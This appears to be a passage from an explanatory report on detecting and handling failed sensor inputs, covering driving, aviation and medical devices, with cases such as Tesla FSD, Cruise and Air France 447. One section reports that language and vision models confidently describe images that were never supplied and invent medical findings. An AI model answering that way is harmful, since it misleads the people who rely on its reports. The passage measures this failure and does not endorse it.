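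UP-Fuse, the network that Mohan and colleagues developed, estimates how far to rely on each part of the camera image. In training, the researchers take a picture and a degraded copy of it, for example one that is too dark, and run both through the same camera network. They measure how far the network's internal description of each part of the picture shifts between the two. A smaller network learns to predict this shift, d, from the degraded copy alone, since a car in use has no clean copy for comparison. UP-Fuse then multiplies the camera's contribution by

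exp(−d)

before adding it to the lidar's. A part with a predicted shift of 0 keeps its full weight, one with a shift of 1 keeps 37%, and one with a shift of 3 keeps 5%.

This weighting limited the loss to 1.2 points when the cameras failed. It also helped when the researchers simulated a slipped mounting that left the camera and lidar misaligned. At a misalignment of five degrees, UP-Fuse lost 4.4 points and IAL lost 8.3. Training on degraded pictures without the weighting reduced the score with working sensors from 79.6 to 78.9, because the network came to rely too little on its cameras. Adding the weighting raised the score to 80.7.

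A car that could reliably detect a camera failure might still do better to switch to a separate lidar network than to rely on UP-Fuse. IAL's lidar-only version scored 77.0, against 73.7 for UP-Fuse without cameras, and it also did better at night. UP-Fuse also never reduces the weight of the lidar, so if the lidar failed silently, it would use the faulty data at full weight.

*SARFusion* (2026) extends the idea to both sensors. Its detector estimates reliability for the whole scene, because fog can affect all of it, and for each possible object, because the camera may see one car but not another. It then chooses a camera, lidar or combined branch for each object.

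Another approach is to repair the corrupted data inside the detector. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) worked with an existing camera-and-lidar detector and driving scenes with added corruption. The detector's score for finding cars fell from 85.9 out of 100 on clean data to 45.1 in fog and 34.6 in snow. The score was still 85.0 when the lidar returned fewer points, so a developer who tested only that fault would have missed the drops in fog and snow.

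Thai and colleagues left the detector unchanged and trained small networks to correct the camera and lidar features just before the detector used them. The score rose to 60.3 in fog and 54.7 in snow, and stayed at 86.0 on clean data. The correction works without a signal that a sensor has failed, but it does not report a failure either. In snow, the car would keep driving with much worse detection, and nothing would make it slow down or stop. The network that Brandt and colleagues tested on the skidpad had the same drawback.

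### Tesla's degradation detection

Fog or glare can hide an obstacle from a camera without interrupting the stream of images. If the driving software then detects no vehicle ahead, its output is the same as for an empty road. A car that relies on cameras therefore needs a separate check on whether the images are clear enough. Tesla developed such a check, a *degradation detection system*, when it began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021.

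In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, after reports of four crashes involving it. A driver has to supervise the software. By the time the agency finished its preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

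Most of Tesla's account comes from what it told the agency. It submitted its report on the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Its own analysis found that the update, had it been installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. It states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

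NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, on the day it closed the preliminary evaluation. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is concerned about both the original detection system and the updated one, and it is examining six more incidents. It opened the analysis without knowing when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

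NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla for the measurements that would settle much of the dispute. Tesla has to report how long the system takes to recognize something obscuring its view after it first appears, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. The letter also requests the alert thresholds and counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms for two versions of the software.

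Several of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. The agency asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility or the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether any of these changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A less intrusive alert makes false alarms easier to tolerate, but a driver may not notice it when the fault is real.

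The agency asked Tesla to compare what the software can do with the company's public statements, including a post by Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions". The letter gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

The nine crashes do not show how often the detection system fails, because crash reports leave out the occasions when it warned a driver in time and the failures that caused no crash. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes. It has requested monthly mileage figures, which would give a crash rate, but calculating a detection rate also requires a count of how often visibility was poor.

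### Smoke at a fire scene

Zoox's robotaxis carry several kinds of sensor, so they should be less exposed to this problem than cars with only cameras. On 20 June 2026, one with nobody inside approached a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how the car entered the scene, which had no cones around it, then braked hard and tried to steer away before stopping. A remote operator guided it as it reversed out. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind.

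The company recalled the software in all 105 of its vehicles because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The entry for the cause is blank in the recall report, so the report does not show whether the sensors supplied too little information or the software misinterpreted what they supplied. Smoke can make cameras and lidar fail together because both depend on light. Radar is less affected because it uses longer waves, but it gives a coarser picture.

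Zoox first directed its fleet away from active fires, then released new software on 15 July, 25 days after the event. It could update every affected vehicle at once because it owns and operates them all. Other operators may have similar problems at emergency scenes. According to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the top US vehicle-safety official had complained a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders.

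### Glucose sensors that read low

The faulty FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors described earlier show how hard it can be to detect an error with only one sensor. A sensor that reads 30% too low from the day it is fitted gives 126 milligrams per decilitre when the true value is 180, and an hour later it might give 140 when the true value is 200. Each reading is consistent with the last, so a detector that predicts the next value from earlier ones has no large residual to flag.

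Abbott (2025) announced the problem on 24 November 2025 after internal testing, and traced it to one of several production lines. The correction covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, but about half had already expired or been used, so the warning came too late for many wearers. By then, Abbott had received 736 reports of severe events and seven reports of deaths worldwide, all potentially associated with the fault. Of these, 57 of the severe events and none of the deaths were reported in the United States. The FDA later put the recall in its most serious class.

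Wearers could look up a sensor's serial number on a website, and Abbott replaced the affected sensors. It also told people to use a blood glucose meter when a reading did not match their symptoms or expectations. This advice helps only if the wearer already has a reason to doubt the reading, which someone who felt well or was asleep would not have. Routine blood tests would catch more faults, but they would require the finger-pricks that the sensor is meant to replace.

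A manufacturer can also look for errors that no single wearer could detect. Suppose a person's average reading typically differs by 20 milligrams per decilitre from one sensor to the next. A wearer who sees a change of 20 then cannot tell whether the sensor is faulty. Averaged over 10,000 wearers, the normal variation shrinks to 0.2, so a production line whose sensors all read 5 too low would stand out. If only 1% of its sensors were faulty and read 50 too low, the average would fall by 0.5, which is much easier to miss.

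### False satellite positions in the cockpit

Some wrong inputs are deliberate. Satellite navigation receivers calculate their position from very weak radio signals. *Jamming* drowns out those signals, so the receiver can't calculate a position and the input is missing. *Spoofing* sends imitation signals, so the receiver calculates a false position and may report it as valid.

An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position, height and direction of travel with a stored map of the ground. If the map shows high ground ahead, the system warns the pilots to pull up. If spoofing moves the calculated position from the sea to a mountain range 100 kilometres away, the alarm sounds even though the aircraft is still over water. A false position over the sea is more dangerous, because it could suppress the warning as an aircraft approaches a real mountain.

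Airliners have other instruments that can expose the error. A radio altimeter measures the height above the ground directly below without satellites or a map, and older kinds of terrain warning depend on it, but it can't detect a steep mountain ahead. Inertial navigation calculates position from the aircraft's own movements, so a sudden jump of 100 kilometres in the satellite position would produce an enormous residual. A spoofed position that moves away gradually is harder to catch, for the same reason as the drifting airspeed reading. Some aircraft use satellite positions to correct the inertial ones, so the error can spread to the inertial system and weaken it as a check.

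GPS interference has become much more common. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency reported in June 2025 that GPS signal losses rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. According to IATA's safety report for 2024, spoofing incidents rose by 500% in a single year, though part of that rise may be because crews have learned to recognize and report spoofing. Neither figure counts false terrain warnings, so the risk from those is harder to measure.

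### Answers about images that never arrived

Language models and vision-language models, which answer questions about text and images, can fail even when an input is missing entirely. They usually have no fixed list of expected inputs and no mask to mark which ones are missing. If a hospital's software fails to attach an X-ray, the model still receives the question about what the X-ray shows, and it may answer as if the image were there.

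*Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test in which the company removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, but kept the questions. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Training can evidently reduce the problem greatly, although 9% would be far too high for a device that reads X-rays.

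*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models described images that nobody had supplied, and that their invented medical findings were biased towards disease. Models also scored well on medical image tests without the images. In the most extreme case, a model that had seen no images ranked first on a set of questions about chest X-rays. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image. Scores fell markedly when the researchers told models that there was no image and asked them to guess, so the models' behaviour depended on whether the question implied that an image was present.

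The problem extends to text. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should have declined to answer, including some that lacked necessary information. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average.

Ordinary software can catch a missing image by checking for an attachment before it passes the question to the model. This check takes little computation and doesn't depend on the model's judgment. It would not catch faulty inputs, such as a blank image or another patient's X-ray. Checking the patient's identity in the image file would catch some X-rays that belong to the wrong patient.

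### Testing with deliberate faults

Developers can directly measure how well a system detects faults by *fault injection*, which means inserting known faults and recording the system's response. They corrupt recordings from working sensors with stuck values, drift, spikes or fog, varying the size and starting time of each fault. Because they know when each fault began, they can calculate how many faults the system flags and how long it takes to flag them.

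A flag is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. A car travelling at 20 metres a second needs 60 metres to stop, as calculated earlier. If fog hides an obstacle 100 metres away, the car has 40 metres, or two seconds, to detect the fog and start braking. If the detector always took three seconds, the car would hit the obstacle even with a detection rate of 100%.

The timing of a fault also matters. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) tested programs that monitor the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, where sensors tend to fail as the plasma is about to become unstable. When the benchmark corrupted the last few readings before such an event, one neural network that had given useful alarms detected none of the events. Filling in average values restored detection to 100%, even though repeating the last reading had worked better for random gaps. But that rate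 means little without the false-alarm rate, since a program that sounds its alarm constantly also detects every event. Tests with randomly timed faults could also have missed the fault on Qantas Flight 72, which required a second spike just as the 1.2-second hold ended.

Testing a detector takes many repetitions. If it catches all of 300 injected faults, the developer can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 1% of faults like those. Thai and colleagues' driving test has 20 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, so 300 runs of each kind at each level would total 30,000, which is practical on recordings but not in traffic. Measuring false alarms requires a separate test on healthy sensors. To show with the same confidence that a glucose monitor raises no more than one false alarm a week, a developer would need about three weeks of wear without a false alarm.

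Most published driving tests, including those of Thai and colleagues, inject faults and measure how well the detector still finds objects, not whether the car would flag the fault and slow down. Mohan and colleagues come closer to testing this by comparing their network's predicted shift with the true one. The correlation was 0.96 when camera data dropped out, 0.73 in fog and 0.69 when the brightness changed, so the estimate was less accurate for the subtler faults. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the number of faults missed at a particular threshold, which a correlation does not provide.

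Faults injected to train or test a detector may not resemble real ones. A detector trained on artificial fog, for example, can learn to recognize features that real fog lacks. Developers should therefore reserve some kinds of fault for testing, and repeat part of the test with real faults, such as a dirty lens, a loose cable or a glucose sensor under pressure.

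## Can a person take over in time?

When a system detects a failed input, it often hands control to a person. An autopilot disconnects, a car alerts its driver to steer, or an insulin pump sounds an alarm and returns to a programmed rate. Designers who plan for this assume that the person is attentive, understands the situation and has practised handling it. They have some reason to rely on people, who can notice things no sensor measures and deal with faults nobody foresaw. Critics reply that automation leaves people inattentive and out of practice.

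### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out this criticism for industrial plants, with examples from aviation. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but one who has spent months only watching may overshoot, correct too far and set the process swinging. It is then hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's handling is causing the swings. Since people usually take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than normal operation requires.

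People lose attention sooner than they lose skill. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails.

An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called to an emergency has to act without that preparation.

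Bainbridge argues that whether a person should take over depends on how easily the system can stop and how much time the operator has. If stopping is simple and cheap, she recommends that the system stop automatically. If it cannot stop but the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, the operator can respond manually. With less time, the operator needs responses practised until they are automatic. For failures that develop within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the system. She also notes that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on operator training, because its operators get so little practice at work.

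### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the accident from the flight recorders.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes, and the measured airspeeds became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, which does not prevent a stall. The aircraft could still fly normally. The pilots needed to hold a suitable pitch and thrust until the speed readings recovered, which usually takes a minute or two.

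| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A co-pilot takes the controls and begins to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and the pilot flying keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain has just returned, and the stall warning stops |
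| After about 2 minutes 10 seconds | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the warning sounds again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The crew received several messages about the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot, but no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. Neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, although one had correctly named the problem within seconds.

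Training had not prepared them well for this situation. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but neither had practised that procedure or manual flying at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. Their stall exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, and they knew the stall warning was coming.

Before the accident, other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and stayed close to their flight paths. But many of them, like the accident crew, had not applied the procedure, and some had taken the stall warning for a false alarm. The BEA found that the airline, Airbus and the regulators had considered the risk under control partly because a procedure existed. The good outcomes on earlier flights had hidden how seldom pilots used it.

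### A warning that stopped when the danger increased

The A330's stall warning sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a limit. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning cannot sound. Engineers included this rule to prevent false alarms, because the vanes that measure the angle need enough airflow to work.

On Flight 447, the angle of attack rose above 40 degrees as the aircraft fell. The measured airspeeds dropped so low that the computers treated the angle readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured airspeeds rose, the angle readings became valid again and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he mistakenly reacted by raising the nose, which stopped the warning.

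This probably did not decide the outcome. The warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without a proper response, and the BEA considers it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned. But the intermittent warning may have made it much harder for him to work out what was happening.

An alarm that depends on a failed input has to distinguish "no danger" from "unable to tell". A safer rule would keep the stall warning on until a valid reading showed that the angle had fallen below the limit. On the ground, a switch on the landing gear could turn it off. The BEA recommended a review of how the warning works at very low measured speeds. In a pilots' forum discussion of that recommendation (Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe, 2012), one poster quotes a European certification rule that requires a stall warning, once started, to continue until the angle has fallen to about where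 the warning began.

The Omnipod 5 pump follows the same principle with its separate alarm for lost readings.

### How long drivers take

Conditionally automated cars let the driver look away from the road but require them to take over on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees.

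In one analysis of 520 takeover cases, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds, 150 metres in 5 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds, all before the driver begins to act. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 113 metres, so a driver who needs 5 seconds to respond stops about 263 metres after the takeover request.

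Takeover times can be much shorter in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Prototype cars often have test drivers who are paid to watch the road, which may explain part of the difference. An ordinary owner watching a film would probably take longer.

How long a driver takes to take over depends partly on the kind of distraction. In one of the reviewed experiments, a phone conversation added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds to young drivers' average times, depending on the traffic, while heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They responded faster to sounds or vibrations than to a visual request alone. *Overall effects of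 non-driving related activities’ characteristics on takeover performance* also found longer times after activities that occupy the hands or block the view of the road.

The slowest drivers take far longer than the average. In another experiment in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data, about one in 12 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 80 more than 10. The situation was not urgent, so some of these drivers may have taken their time.

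Researchers often give drivers a *time budget* of 7 seconds between the request and the point at which the automation reaches its limit. Recommended budgets in the reviewed studies range from 5 to 15 seconds. A longer budget gives a slow driver more of a chance, but it can also lead drivers to take over more slowly. In one experiment, average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second one. A very early request can also look like a false alarm, because the driver can't yet see any reason for it.

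Liang and colleagues therefore suggest adapting the budget to the driver by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) develops this idea with a buffer that has a maximum size. This could work well when the handover is predictable, for example at the end of a motorway. It helps less when a sensor fails without warning, because the car can then offer more time only if it can keep driving safely with its remaining sensors. Predicting the takeover time may also require a driver-facing camera, which can also fail.

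### People who gave up on automated insulin

An insulin pump usually gives a person more time to take over than a car does, but it may hand over control much more often. The MiniMed 670G, released in the US in 2017, was the first commercial pump to adjust background insulin automatically. It required regular finger-prick tests to calibrate its sensor, and it switched out of automatic mode if the user missed a calibration or glucose stayed high for too long.

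In a study published in 2020, Berget and colleagues followed 92 children and young adults who started using the pump. Average time in automation fell from about 66% in the first month to 51% in the sixth, which left users without automation for nearly 12 hours a day. Messer and colleagues, who studied the same group, reported that 30% stopped using automation within six months. The young people complained about calibrations, alarms and the time it took to keep the system working.

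Lal and colleagues found similar results in 2019 among 79 users aged 9 to 61. A third had stopped using automation within a year, and 62% of those who stopped said sensor problems were their main reason. A pump can therefore hand control to the user safely each time and still fail as a treatment, because people tire of the interruptions and turn the automation off.

Later pumps interrupt their users less. In 2022, Silva and colleagues reported that 4,120 users of the MiniMed 780G spent an average of 94% of their time in automation, which leaves about an hour and a half a day without it. Medtronic, which makes the pump, did the analysis using data that users uploaded, so people who gave up early may be missing. The figures also don't measure how well users managed their insulin when automation stopped. If Bainbridge's argument applies here, users could get worse at this as interruptions become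 rarer, because they would have less practice at choosing their own doses.

### Alarms that lose their meaning

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, bases an alarm's priority on how serious the harm could be if nobody responds and how quickly that harm could develop.

| Possible harm | Too fast for a person to correct | Usually time for a person to correct | Slower |
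|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

High-priority alarms flash red, medium-priority alarms flash yellow, and low-priority alarms show a steady light. Different sounds help staff tell the priorities apart without looking. In the cases in the first column, harm can develop faster than a person can usually correct it. An alarm may not prevent that harm, so the device also needs an automatic response.

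Priorities help only if staff still believe the alarms. Drew and colleagues, in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), recorded the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients for 31 days. Each bed produced an average of 187 audible alarms a day. The researchers examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89% of them false. A nurse looking after two such beds for 12 hours would hear about 187 alarms, and checking each for 30 seconds would take more than an hour and a half in total.

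*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that required no action. In a 2015 study at a children's hospital, Bonafide and colleagues found that the more such alarms a nurse had heard from a patient's monitor in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. A designer who adds an alarm for every doubtful reading may delay the response to a real emergency. Combining alarms with the same cause would help, and so would naming that cause, which the messages on Flight 447 did not do.

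### When the alarm itself fails

FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* concerns a fault in the last step, alerting the wearer. Dexcom's handheld receivers display a wearer's glucose and sound an alert when it is dangerously high or low, but the speaker in some of them could fail. According to the FDA's recall database, defective foam or an assembly error could break the contact between the speaker and the circuit board. Dexcom first notified customers on 12 May 2025. MedTech Dive (2025) reported that the company had distributed more than 700,000 of the recalled receivers worldwide. The recall notice lists at least 56 injuries and no deaths.

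If the receiver's speaker is broken, the wearer could sleep through dangerously low glucose even while the sensor and software work perfectly. Silence normally means that glucose is in a safe range, so the wearer would be falsely reassured.

Dexcom told users to test the speaker every time they charged the receiver. If someone charges it every two days and the speaker fails at a random moment, the fault will go unnoticed for a day on average, including one night. The company also warned that a speaker that passes the test may fail later. A second alerting device, such as a phone, would protect against this fault if it received readings directly from the sensor. Engineers could also build in a circuit that continuously checks the speaker's connection, so that detecting the fault would not depend on users remembering to test it.

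### When the machine takes over from the crew

Sometimes the person is the part of the system most likely to fail. Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft that chooses an airport, flies there and lands without a pilot's help. Its first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers. McMillin describes in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* how the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged and landed it near Denver.

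The operator said the pilots remained conscious and capable throughout (Aviation A2Z, *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated*, 2025), although early reports had suggested they were incapacitated. They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged (heise online, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*). The US Federal Aviation Administration told ABC News that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control (*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025).

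Leaving Autoland engaged was reasonable because a lack of oxygen impairs judgment, often before the person notices. If a handover depends on a pilot admitting incapacity, it could come too late. With Autoland already flying, the aircraft would have landed even if one or both pilots had lost consciousness.

The crew might have landed safely without Autoland, so the event does not show that the system saved them. One success is also almost no evidence of how often the system would fail. Automation can replace an impaired pilot only while it has the inputs it needs to fly. Autoland needs working sensors and a reliable position to find a runway, and losing cabin pressure does not necessarily affect either. On Flight 447, by contrast, the autopilot disconnected because its speed readings had failed.

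### Testing a handover

A test of whether a handover is workable should measure the whole sequence, from the start of the fault to the point at which the person has the system under control. The handover fails if

detection time + takeover time + recovery time > time available

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second is 200 metres from an obstacle. Its system takes one second to detect a problem and alert the driver, which uses up 30 metres. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 56. The remaining 114 metres give the driver 3.8 seconds to respond. In the experiment described earlier, young drivers on the phone in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24. That average is just within the limit, but if their response times followed a lognormal distribution, about 39% would respond too late.

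Researchers also have to measure whether the person responds correctly. The co-pilot on Flight 447 took the controls almost at once, so a test that recorded only takeover time would have counted his response as a success. A better test would record whether people identify the failed input, choose the right action and regain stable control.

A realistic test must surprise participants with a failure after a long period in which nothing went wrong. The meta-analysis of 129 studies found that drivers respond faster if they have already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, so each participant can supply only one realistic result. As with injected faults, researchers would need 300 successes in a row to show a failure rate below about 1%, but each success must come from a different person. The participants should include slow, tired and older people, because the product's users will.

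Short experiments cannot show what happens after months of false alarms. Manufacturers can measure this in use by logging every request to take over, how long someone takes to respond, what they do and whether the fault was real. They should also count the people who switch off the alarms or the automation, because a study of only the remaining users will make the handover look better than it is.

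Even a slow or error-prone person may be the best option available. Researchers can test this by simulating the same failures with the person in control and with the fallback controller, giving both only the inputs that still work, and comparing how often harm results under each.

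## Is stopping safe?

If neither a person nor a backup controller can handle a failed input, the system may still be able to stop. Many engineers treat stopping as the default safe state, because a stationary machine is unlikely to run into anything and people have time to find out what went wrong. Critics reply that whether stopping is safe depends on where and when it happens and how many other systems stop at the same time.

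A car that has reached its minimal risk condition may still be in danger. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the SAE document defining the term does not claim to cover safety. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) lists incidents in which automated vehicles caused trouble, often by stopping. In one, a robotaxi in Austin reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. The list cannot show how often stopping does more harm than good, because it comes from press reports and public records, where stops that prevented a crash seldom appear.

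### A rule for stopping or continuing

A system should stop when

E[harm | stop] < E[harm | best degraded mode]

The left side includes the manoeuvre needed to stop, the wait and the return to service. Both sides include harm to outsiders, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind the car. The system has to estimate both using only the inputs that still work.

When a hospital infusion pump adjusts a drug automatically using a monitor's readings and the monitor fails, whether the pump should stop depends on the drug. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure in patients with shock, and the body clears it within minutes. Stopping it could make the patient's blood pressure collapse before a nurse arrives, so it is usually safer to hold a recent rate for a short time and sound an alarm. If the pump is giving a strong opioid and has lost its reading of the patient's breathing, stopping is usually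 safer, because an overdose can stop the patient's breathing, while a pause causes pain that staff can treat.

Whether it is safe for a car to stop on a motorway depends on how long the stop will last. Suppose that a car stopped in a traffic lane has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being hit each minute, that a car on the hard shoulder has a 1-in-100,000 chance, and that help takes 20 minutes to arrive. The table uses invented risks for driving with a damaged sensor.

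| Action | Risk while driving | Risk while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane at once | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Crawl to the hard shoulder and stop | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| Drive slowly to the next exit and park | 2% | 0 | 2% |

Here the car should crawl to the hard shoulder. If it had lost so many sensors that crawling carried a 3% risk, it should stop in its lane instead. It should also stop there if the police could close the road within two minutes, because waiting would then carry only a 0.1% risk.

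Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine what happens after such a stop, which existing rules leave largely unspecified. A remote operator may have to decide whether the car should stay, rejoin the traffic or move to a better place. If it moves, the connection could drop partway, the damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who expected it to stay put could be confused. Sometimes every option is unacceptably risky. Kröger and Brettin suggest that perhaps a car should not drive on a road where it could not stop at an acceptable risk, even if it can drive there perfectly well. They worked through five causes of a stop in brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants and assigned no probabilities, so they identify the options but do not show which is safest.

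Stopping an aircraft can go from safe to unsafe within seconds during take-off. Before take-off, the crew calculate a decision speed, V1. They can still stop on the remaining runway below that speed, but above it they normally continue into the air even if an engine fails. If a system fails in flight, the aircraft has to keep flying in its best degraded mode until it can land.

### The Cruise collision

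On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which had nobody inside, belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It stopped, and then its software commanded a move to a better place. Cruise later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined the timelines from both.

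| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts moving again to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote assistants connect to its video and sound while it is still moving |
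| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 seconds | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured but survived. Without the degraded mode, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet.

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found three errors behind the car's decision to drive on. The software did not detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own location. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognize that she was trapped. In effect, the car chose between stopping and moving based on a picture of the scene that contained an undetected fault.

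The manoeuvre was meant to clear the lane, as critics of stranded robotaxis had been demanding, and Koopman suggests that their criticism may have influenced the design. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath the car, and that a short wait for remote help is worth the disruption. In this case the remote assistants connected at most about three seconds after the car first stopped. They would have needed longer to understand the scene, but delaying traffic for a minute is justified when someone may be trapped.

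Koopman did no investigation of his own. He warns that parts of the published report are heavily redacted, and recommends assuming that it shows Cruise in the best possible light. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. By then, regulators were also concerned that Cruise had not promptly told them that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

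A robotaxi that waits for human help can also hold up traffic. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes also asked a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

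Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in driverless cars. Some signals were dark from noon, but requests did not greatly exceed their usual level until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers retrieved the rest. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

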